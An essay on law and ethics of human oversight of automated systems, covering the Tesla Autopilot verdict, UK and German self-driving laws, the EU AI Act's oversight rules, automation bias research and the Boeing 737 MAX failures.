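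The split of fault would also have a very different effect if the injured person had been driving. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. A badly hurt supervising driver can lose her whole claim because she was somewhat more to blame than the company, while a bystander can collect from the company either way.

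Juries have also decided for Tesla. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury readily concluded that Tesla bore no blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Many cases never reach a jury. In 2023 a Model S on Autopilot drove at about 70 mph into a fire engine parked across its lane on a California motorway, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. This crash resembles the stopped van much more than the Key Largo crash does, but Tesla settled the case on confidential terms in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

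### The appeal

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle the Key Largo case for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). After the verdict, it asked Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, arguing again that McGee alone was at fault and that the car had no defect. Bloom refused in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

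The business groups supporting Tesla have focused partly on the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the $200 million award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But that finding compares the driver's fault with Tesla's, and punishment should depend on how badly the company itself behaved. Someone who helps set fire to a building is still guilty of arson if an accomplice did most of the work. Florida allows punitive damages against a car maker only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter, and a company could meet that test even if its customer behaved worse.

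Whether Tesla did meet it is a harder question. In another Autopilot case in February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages because the evidence indicated that the system was "state-of-the-art" and complied with industry standards. Bloom thought her case was different because she had evidence that federal investigators had urged Tesla years earlier to restrict where drivers could use Autopilot, that rival companies had done so, and that Tesla could have too. "Can" matters here as well, since it is much easier to call a company reckless for leaving out a safeguard it could have built.

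The Chamber objects that the verdict would force manufacturers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. Courts have good reason to be careful, because juries see the one crash a feature might have prevented and not the cost of fitting it to every car. But the case of the tugs shows why industry practice can't be the whole test. If it were, manufacturers could avoid liability for omitting a cheap safeguard as long as none of them adopted it.

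The Miami jury could at least consider the fault of both the driver and the company. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged only the safety operator, so a criminal court never had to consider how much of the fault was Uber's.

### Two laws that let the driver look away

Lawsuits like this one settle responsibility years after a crash. Britain and Germany have tried to settle part of the question in advance for cars that can drive themselves for some of a journey and then hand control back to the driver.

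Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the legal role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in the car and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. Under section 47, she commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. This protection ends after a "transition demand". The road safety charity PACTS, in *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), defines this as a timed demand from the vehicle that she take control. PACTS notes that she remains responsible for other things, such as keeping the car roadworthy.

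Under section 1a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, as published by Haufe, a person who activates a highly or fully automated driving function is still the driver even when she isn't steering. Section 1b loosens her duties by letting her turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls. But she must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals her to, or when she realises, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer hold.

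| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Her role while the car drives | User-in-charge | Driver |
| Must she watch the road? | No | No, but she must stay ready to take over |
| When must she take over? | Within the time allowed by a transition demand | Without delay, after a request or when obvious circumstances require it |
| Who judges whether she was quick enough? | The length of the period is set in advance | A court, case by case |

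British law demands less attention than German law. A user-in-charge only has to notice a signal designed to get her attention, and people do that fairly well. A German driver may also have to notice obvious trouble that the car has missed, and how hard that is depends on what "obvious" means. If it means obvious to someone watching the road, she would have to keep checking, and the right to look away would be worth very little. It could instead mean obvious to someone who is reading, which the law allows. That would cover smoke from the dashboard or other drivers hooting at her, but probably not a stopped van. Only the second reading gives her a duty she can reliably fulfil.

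The German wording is also vaguer about time. A Bundestag paper explains that taking over without delay means "without culpable hesitation", and that courts must judge this in each case. When parliament was considering the law, the German consumer federation vzbv complained in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the draft didn't define how early a "timely" request has to come. A flexible rule lets a court excuse a driver who took eight seconds for a good reason. But she can't know beforehand how long she has, and hindsight bias may work against her in court.

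A fixed period avoids this but can be unfair in a different way, because a driver loses her immunity when the time runs out, even if she is still confused. So the British approach is fair only if the period is long enough for nearly everybody. In effect, the law has to establish that drivers can take over before it requires them to, because section 7 of the Act allows a car to be authorised only if it gives people enough time to take over and can deal safely with the situation if they don't.

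The British law also covers the moments just after a handover. Suppose the car pulls out in front of a lorry and the woman takes the wheel a second before they collide. She is now the driver, and under ordinary rules she might be prosecuted. But section 47(3) of the Act protects her if the offence results from something the car did earlier, unless her own driving since taking the wheel also contributed by falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". She only has to do what such a driver could do in one second, which may be nothing.

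Under both British and German law, an injured person can get compensation without proving that the driver was at fault. In Britain, a separate 2018 Act makes the insurer pay first when an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In Germany, according to a 2026 Bundestag research paper, the vehicle's keeper is strictly liable. The driver is liable only if she was at fault, but she has to prove that she wasn't, which could be difficult if she was looking away when the law allowed it.

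The German rules have been in force since 21 June 2017. The British immunity did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. The government has said it plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so British drivers probably can't rely on the immunity yet.

The woman on the motorway couldn't rely on either law, even once both are in force. The German right to look away starts at Level 3, and under the British Act a car doesn't count as driving itself if somebody has to monitor it in order to intervene. Both countries lift the duty to watch only when the car can manage without a person watching. With every Level 2 system, the driver keeps the whole duty, even though she has to watch for hours with nothing else to do.

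## Do rules requiring human oversight ask for something people can do?

Many people supervise software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or reads scans, and some laws now require this supervision. The best known is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. The Act mostly leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle rules, so it does little for the woman on the motorway. But a bank or hospital that gives someone a similar supervisory job will have to follow it.

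### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The Act splits the work between the "provider", who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", who uses it professionally. Under Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

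- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must then find overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if there is reason to think that using it as instructed is dangerous.

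Neither article gives the overseer herself a duty. Article 14 requires that she be able to override a bad recommendation, but doesn't require her to do so. This is close to turning "ought implies can" into an instruction to companies to make sure that she can. If a bank tells a clerk to check 300 credit decisions a day but gives her no power to reverse any of them, the bank, rather than the clerk, is breaking the rules.

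But her employer will normally make oversight part of her job, which gives her a duty under her contract. A doctor may also have a duty under professional rules and negligence law. Neither article contains a rule that these duties lapse if the company hasn't enabled her to fulfil them. A deployer can also be a single person acting professionally, so a doctor with her own practice may have to assign the oversight to herself.

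Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt. The second person helps more if the two make different mistakes. If each accepts a wrong match 30% of the time, independently of the other, they both accept it 9% of the time. But if they make the same mistakes, because the two faces look alike, they both accept it 30% of the time.

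### A delay and a loophole

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to delay them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need independent safety checks.

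The amending law also weakened companies' more general duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They now only have to take measures to support this. Article 26 still requires training for overseers, but it doesn't say how much. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody explains how to comply. The Commission has promised guidelines on the duties, but its draft covers only which systems count as high-risk.

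The draft does address one obvious way to avoid the rules, which is to have a person approve whatever the system recommends and then claim that a human made the decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft's statement that involving a person "has no effect" on whether a system counts as high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that involving a person doesn't change what the system is for, and that because the Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, having oversight can't exempt a system from the category.

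*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes the draft more narrowly. On its account, the draft says that a person who can't in fact overturn the output doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The wording quoted by Data Protection Report applies this even to a person who can overturn the output. On either reading, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a powerless reviewer. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

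Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a provider can decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. It might argue, for example, that the system only supports a human assessment and isn't meant to replace or influence it. But people may defer even to a system that is only meant to support them, and if the system isn't classed as high-risk, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to make them aware of that tendency.

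### Does it help to know about your own bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls explicitly on providers alone. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but psychologists also trace the bias to tiredness, workload, training and the working environment, which the employer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think it plausible to read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty, although it doesn't mention the bias.

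Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will think they can meet the duty with a warning in the manual, like the one in a car's manual telling the driver to stay alert. They reject this interpretation because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, a provider has to check whether its warnings work, and an overseer who keeps deferring to the machine may be evidence that the provider has not met the duty.

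Laux and Ruschemeier say it is uncertain whether lawmakers thought awareness of automation bias would be enough, and they don't claim to know that it is. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites discouraging research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify what the machine did.

A radiologist who is warned that she agrees too readily with a program that is right about 95 scans in 100 still doesn't know which five to doubt. If she decides to reject ten recommendations and can only choose them at random, she will usually reject nine or ten correct ones and may not catch any of the wrong ones. Laux and Ruschemeier warn about this kind of overcorrection, which can harm the people the decisions are about. The warning would help her more if it led her to ask for more time or for information the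 program didn't have.

It would also be hard to prove in court that automation bias had occurred. One wrong approval doesn't show that the reviewer was biased, since she might have made the same mistake without the system, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions. Sometimes it isn't clear that the decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment program whose provider says it should select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. It invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably call the result either unfair or an accident of small numbers.

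An overseer could also cite these problems in her own defence, because a single mistake can't show that she was careless if it can't show that she was biased.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms that governments use. Of these, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American programs that predict crime or child neglect. He found three approaches.

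| What the policy calls for | Number of policies | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An agency can comply by having someone approve everything |
| Human discretion to override the machine | 14 | People tend to override the wrong decisions |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Nobody defines it, and the usual remedies seldom improve decisions |

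The first objection is now somewhat weaker in Europe. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a 2023 Court of Justice ruling on credit scores. The court held that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the machine's output, even when a person has the power to decide otherwise.

The other two objections depend on evidence about what people do. London police officers who checked a live facial recognition system judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. Green says American judges err in the other direction, often detaining defendants whom a risk-assessment program recommends releasing. In some studies, explanations of the program's output, which are supposed to help, made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green thinks the underlying problem is the irony Bainbridge pointed out, that people have to check a machine chosen because it outperforms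 them.

Green concludes that people are "unable" to do what the policies ask, but some of his evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. A judge who detains more people than the program recommends may simply be less willing to take risks with public safety. That may be bad policy, but it doesn't show that she couldn't recognise a mistake. This explanation fits less well with the finding that judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Still, as with the radar operators, the fact that people mostly didn't do something doesn't by itself show that they couldn't. The distinction matters less to a lawmaker, because a safeguard that people could make work but usually don't is still a poor safeguard.

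Green also objects to conflicting instructions. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a program's risk scores in sentencing as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. It upheld a sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score that can't change any decision has no use, and he is right about the court's reason for upholding the sentence. The general rule makes more sense, since a score can influence a sentence without determining it, but the rule gives judges little guidance on how much influence is too much.

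Green's most serious charge is that human oversight policies shift blame onto front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology, and the detective was disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the detective could have investigated properly, but the chief and the companies that sold the system had decided that officers would work from matches that were nearly always false.

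### Showing that staff can do the job

Green wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. If it planned to have staff oversee the algorithm, it would then have to test whether people could do this, first in quick experiments with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. After adopting the system, the agency would keep monitoring how staff behaved. It would also have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

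Until an agency has such evidence, Green thinks everyone should assume that oversight will probably fail. In effect, the agency has to show that people can oversee the algorithm before it requires them to. If it skips this step, its leaders shouldn't blame staff for failing at a task nobody should have given them. Staff could still be held accountable, but Green would temper their accountability according to whether the agency should have been using the algorithm and whether people could reasonably be expected to oversee it.

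This seems fair, and it would be easier to apply than asking after each mistake what one tired clerk could have noticed. A clerk who misses most errors has something to explain if tests show that trained staff catch nine in ten under normal conditions, but not if they catch one in ten. But an afternoon's test may overstate how well people will perform over years in the job, so the later monitoring matters. The results would also be averages, so a clerk who had twice the normal workload that day could still have an excuse.

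### The case for requiring a person anyway

Green doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone, and there are good reasons not to. People do catch some errors. In a study he mentions, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistakes made by a program that helps them decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Most of the evidence he cites against oversight also comes from tasks that people do badly even without a machine, such as predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again.

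Some forms of oversight don't require anyone to spot an error at the critical moment. An official who notices over several weeks that a benefits program keeps rejecting people from the same hostel has plenty of time to suspend it. An official can also listen to reasons the program has no way of recording, and make an exception for a man who missed an appointment because his mother had died that morning. This takes authority and a little time, but no unusual powers of attention.

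The AI Act can also be defended as a rule about machines. If a provider may sell a high-risk system only when people can oversee it effectively, the Act doesn't demand the impossible of overseers, because it keeps systems they can't oversee off the market. This reading is attractive, but the rule will be difficult to enforce. As Bauer points out, a regulator can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but can't easily see whether she can override the system when it matters.

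The authority to disagree is also of little use to people who are punished for using it, and McClune argues that companies tend to penalise the person who overrides the system. She also mentions a report that several contractors who graded the answers of OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do it. They may have been lazy, but people given more to check than they can read often look for a way to avoid reading it.

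### A citation and a scan

Taken literally, a ban on systems that people can't check would exclude some of the most useful ones. A duty to check can demand more or less of people, depending on what there is to check.

In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* for filing a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were invented. He had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and then used other AI programs to check them for mistakes, but he hadn't read the result before filing it. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file.

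This duty easily satisfies "ought implies can". Looking up 23 quotations at ten minutes each takes less than four hours. The quotations stayed on the page until the lawyer was ready to check them, so he didn't have to stay alert for something that might appear at any moment. If he was short of time, he could have left some out. The opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either, so people evidently do fail at this task, but they fail because they don't check the quotations.

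Suppose a hospital buys a program that finds tumours from faint patterns spread across thousands of pixels, and tells a doctor to verify each finding. Htin uses a similar example in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. The hospital bought the program because it detects what doctors can't see, so the doctor can't confirm a finding by looking harder, and training, rest or the threat of a lawsuit won't help her do it.

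She can still make sure the scan belongs to the right patient, ask whether the finding fits his symptoms, and order a biopsy. She can also rely on the program's record. If 80 of the last 100 patients it flagged turned out to have cancer, she has an excellent reason to investigate the next one even if the scan looks normal to her. Doctors already use blood tests this way, without seeing the molecules. The only unfair thing would be to make her sign a form saying she had verified the pattern, and then blame her when the pattern turned out to mean nothing.

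How jurors judge a radiologist's mistake may depend on what an AI found and how often its alarms are false. In a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people to imagine that a patient was suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was always the same. In the brain bleed version, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI. The figure rose to about 73% when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. It fell to about 50% when participants also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false.

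Radiologists can normally see a brain bleed, so this is an easier task than checking Htin's tumours. But the result suggests that a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI faces a greater legal risk than one who never had an AI. That gives her a reason to agree with it, which defeats the purpose of having her check it. Jurors became more lenient, though, once they knew how often the AI was wrong, so a court that wants to be fair to her should hear evidence of the AI's error rate.

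### Judging the employer's precautions

Htin would have courts look at the organisation that gave her the task. He starts from a formula by Learned Hand, the American judge who decided the case of the tugs without radios. Someone is negligent if he fails to take a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution is for the doctor to verify a pattern she can't see, B is effectively infinite, and the formula says that she wasn't negligent. This is a legal route to much the same result as "blame implies can". By itself, however, it would leave an injured patient with nobody to sue.

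Htin responds by applying the formula to precautions that somebody could have taken. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job around human limits, at least for high-risk uses. It would have to train staff for the system's failures as well as its normal operation, and show them when the system was outside the conditions it was built for. Suppose giving radiologists enough time for each scan would cost a hospital €200,000 a year. If rushing them creates a one in two chance each year of a missed cancer that causes a €1 million loss, the expected loss is €500,000, so the hospital is negligent. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is €100,000, so the hospital isn't negligent.

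Htin says that a breach would be "mathematically evident" when a deployer skips these steps to save money and someone is harmed. That is too optimistic, because hospitals rarely know the probability of harm, P. He partly recognises this, since he also wants deployers to report serious failures and near misses to a central database, which would gradually supply the numbers. Until then, courts would have to estimate P, as they do in other negligence cases, but they would be judging a decision that managers had time to think about.

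The proposal would help a clerk or doctor whose employer had asked for the impossible, but not the California lawyer, whose job was workable. Htin says more about when the employer should be liable than about when the worker should not be.

He would also have courts presume that a developer had been negligent if its AI caused harm that nobody could explain, unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Companies would know what they had to do, but they may meet the standard without making oversight any easier. For deployers, Htin recommends a list of 36 questions about how people and AI work together, drawn up by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. A hospital could answer all of them and still give its radiologists only 90 seconds for each scan. If it had to run the kind of test Green proposes, with errors planted among correct answers, it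 would find out how many of the errors its radiologists caught.

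## How should systems be designed so that the supervisor can intervene?

If a hospital plants errors among a program's findings and its radiologists miss most of them, the hospital has learned that the radiologists can't reliably do what it asks. It could stop blaming them for the errors they miss, which would be fair but wouldn't help the patients. Or it could change the job until the radiologists can catch the errors.

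### A duty to make duties possible

In a 1980 argument about moral dilemmas, the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus gave general support for the second response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of Agamemnon, who ought to save his daughter and ought to lead the Greek troops to Troy, but can't do both. Marcus argued that we have a second-order duty to avoid such conflicts by acting so that we can do everything we ought to do. For example, we shouldn't make two promises if we can't keep both.

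Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel apply her idea to engineers in an article reprinted in PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics* (2014). They deny that "ought" implies "can" when "can" means physically or economically possible. But they think we ought to make it true:

O(O p → ◇p)

Their principle is that it ought to be the case that whatever is obligatory is possible. In one example, a parent feels obliged to go to the neighbours' house-warming party but has to look after a baby. In ancient Greece the parent would have had to choose, but a baby monitor makes it possible to do both. They conclude that engineers have a "higher order moral obligation" to ensure that people can do what they ought to do.

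If we accept the ordinary maxim that "ought implies can", a driver who can't brake in time has no duty to do so. She therefore has no impossible duty, and the car satisfies the formula however badly its engineers designed it. We can avoid this by leaving out the driver's duty and requiring instead that nobody make other people's safety depend on a person doing something she is unable to do. This puts the emphasis on protecting the man in the van, who needs protection whether or not the driver has a duty to provide it.

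Van den Hoven and colleagues admit that technology can also create new conflicts. Prenatal tests, for example, gave parents a painful choice that they didn't have before. Similarly, partly automated cars have given drivers the new task of watching a car drive itself for hours.

### When nobody can do it

Marcus's duty is an ideal that people can't always live up to. But companies have less excuse than most people, because a company that can't make a supervisor's task possible can still change the task, remove the supervisor's duty to intervene, or keep the product off the market.

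Changing the task is often the best choice. If a clerk can't properly check 300 decisions a day, her employer could have her investigate the 20 most doubtful ones instead.

Removing the duty can avoid the problem without solving it. Van den Hoven and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who warned that weakening our moral code just to avoid dilemmas amounts to "an abdication of morality". If a manufacturer deleted the sentence in its manual that tells drivers to watch the road, no driver would have an impossible duty, but the cars would still hit vans. The manufacturer should remove the duty only when something else protects the people in the vans, as in the British and German laws that let a driver look away only if the car can manage without her watching.

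Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) say in *Meaningful human control* that people must be free to decide that using AI is unacceptable in some contexts. This decision is easy if the machine is dangerous without a supervisor and nobody can supervise it, but harder if the machine is better than the people it replaces. Suppose a hospital's doctors miss 15 cancers in 100 and a program misses five, but the doctors can't tell which five. Refusing to use the program would leave ten more of every 100 cancer patients undiagnosed. The hospital should probably use the program, but it should describe it as unsupervised and take responsibility for the program's mistakes instead of having a doctor sign each result.

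### What a supervisor needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions that a supervisor must meet to reduce risk effectively.

| Condition | What it requires | How a job can fail to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does or what results from it | The stop button doesn't work, or nobody acts on her objections |
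| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise the risk and choose a response | She has only a few seconds to understand a warning |
| Self-control | She can decide what to do, carry it out and keep her attention on the task | The work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | She must make hiring fairer, but her employer also wants her to invite only the top-scoring candidates |

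They argue that the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. So if a company puts someone in a job where she lacks power, knowledge or self-control, she can't make the system much safer and she isn't responsible when it fails. The dull job in the table, overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, is their own example. Their view is more generous to the supervisor than Clarke's is to Ann, the driver who missed a stop sign while thinking about her work.

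But we can't simply apply these conditions after a crash. An operator who is looking at her phone doesn't know that somebody is crossing the road, so under a literal reading of the conditions, she lacks epistemic access and isn't responsible. To blame her, we have to trace her ignorance to her choice to look at the phone, or say that she had access because she only needed to look up. The conditions are more useful beforehand, as a checklist for the people who design the job.

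Gaube and colleagues build on this list and distinguish two things a supervisor needs to act. "Oversight capability" covers the supervisor's authority, skill, willingness and understanding of the situation. "Intervention feasibility" covers whether the action is available, whether there is time for it, and what its downsides would be.

The distinction helps a designer decide what to fix. If a van comes into view too late for anyone to stop, training the driver to brake won't help. If a nurse could stop a faulty pump by pressing a button but her hospital hasn't authorised her to press it, she needs authorisation rather than a better button. The risk of being punished for intervening is easier to overlook. A factory worker may have a working button that stops the whole production line, but if she expects to lose her job over a false alarm, she will probably wait until she is certain, which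 may be too late.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is a more general standard that came out of debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature. A car that drives past a school at full speed as the children are leaving fails this condition, even if it stays within the speed limit. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, both technically and morally. This is different from tracing blame to an earlier choice.

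A car could meet both conditions and still leave its driver helpless. Its engineers might understand it very well, and it might respond to the right reasons nearly all the time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore add more practical requirements, including a rule from Frank Flemisch, who studies how people and machines share control:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for what she has the authority to control, and should have authority only over what she is able to control. A driver who gets an alert at the last second has full authority over the brakes but almost no ability to use them in time. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues also connect responsibility, authority and ability to accountability.

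The symbols look more precise than they are, because nobody can measure responsibility and ability on the same scale. But the rule shows which corrections would work. A company can give the driver an earlier alert, which increases her ability, or reduce her responsibility. It can't solve the problem by reminding her that she may take over, because having the authority to intervene doesn't make her more able to do it. The rule also makes more sense for blame than for payment, since a car owner can reasonably pay for insurance against crashes that she can't prevent.

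### The pilots Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle, so one faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

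According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the problem and immediately counteract it with their normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow a memorised procedure that included cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed these assumptions. Partly because of them, Boeing classified the failure as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which determined how strict the safety requirements were.

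Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser and not the faulty sensor that might cause it. In a real aircraft, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings. Pilots in the air therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, which the simulator test had not required.

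Three crews faced this failure in the air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew corrected the pitch several times before they noticed that the aircraft was repeatedly pushing its own nose down. The captain cut the power to the motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut the power again. They landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but only partly the last few times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

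In March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight apparently did cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on their control columns to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the power seems to have been back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB press release that the report was about this gap and did not analyse the pilots' actions. The first crew landed safely, so the failure was survivable, and someone judging the other crews might take that into account. But a designer needs to know whether almost every crew could survive it, including tired crews with several alarms going off. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but they show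 that Boeing couldn't take the pilots' response for granted.

New instructions didn't solve the problem. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency order that described the failure in more detail and told pilots to leave the power off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a given design. When the MAX returned to service in late 2020, its new software compared two sensors and disabled MCAS if they disagreed. Pilots no longer had to recover the aircraft when a single sensor failed, which was much safer than asking them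 to get better at it.

### Which remedies work?

One remedy is to warn the supervisor earlier, and eight seconds' warning was enough for drivers in a simulator. But a car can give this notice only for problems it can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, and not for a van it hasn't detected. Extra warnings can also interfere with each other. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention and delay their response, and French investigators found that a series of failure messages hadn't helped the crew of the Air France jet that crashed in 2009 work out what was wrong. A designer who adds an alarm should therefore first find out which others will go off at the same time.

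A camera that watches the driver can detect that she is reading her phone, but not whether she is thinking about the road, as the crashes in Victor's test-track study showed. Monitoring therefore works better against deliberate distractions than against involuntary lapses. It could still help with some lapses if it alerted the driver that she was looking around less than she had been an hour earlier. Sterz and colleagues suggest that training could also teach people to notice sooner when they are becoming inattentive. A driver has to notice that her attention is fading before she can decide to take over the steering or stop for a break in response.

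Some of the oldest evidence supports shorter shifts. Mackworth's participants recovered completely after half an hour's rest. Two operators could take turns every half hour, though this would double the wage bill. A motorist has nobody to take turns with, but her car could hand the steering back to her for ten minutes in every 40. Changing the division of work helped Parasuraman's participants, and regular driving would also keep her in practice. The drawback is that she would have to do some of the driving she bought the car to avoid. Breaks also only restore people's initial performance, and even fresh supervisors miss rare errors.

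An employer can make errors less rare by planting some. Suppose a clerk checks 1,000 decisions a day and one of them is wrong. Her employer adds ten wrong ones, so slightly more than 1% of the decisions she sees are wrong. If her work followed the pattern of the baggage-screening game, her chance of catching the real error would rise from about one in four to about nine in ten. But the game's figures were for particular kinds of item, so planted errors would probably help her catch only real errors that resemble the planted ones.

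The employer can also use the planted faults to measure how well she can do the job. If she catches 160 of the 200 she sees over 20 working days, her detection rate is about 80%, give or take five or six percentage points. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, argue that companies can make oversight effective only by measuring and revising it in this way. Drivers and pilots should be tested in a simulator, because planting a real hazard, such as a stopped van on a motorway, would be dangerous.

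Designers can also give people less to check. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set contains only one answer, the program acts on it. If it contains several, a reviewer chooses among them. On some tasks, people working with such a program made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from the set. The reviewer knows when her judgment matters and doesn't have to look for one error among hundreds of good answers. But the 95% is an average over all cases, so the program will sometimes act on a wrong answer that the reviewer never sees.

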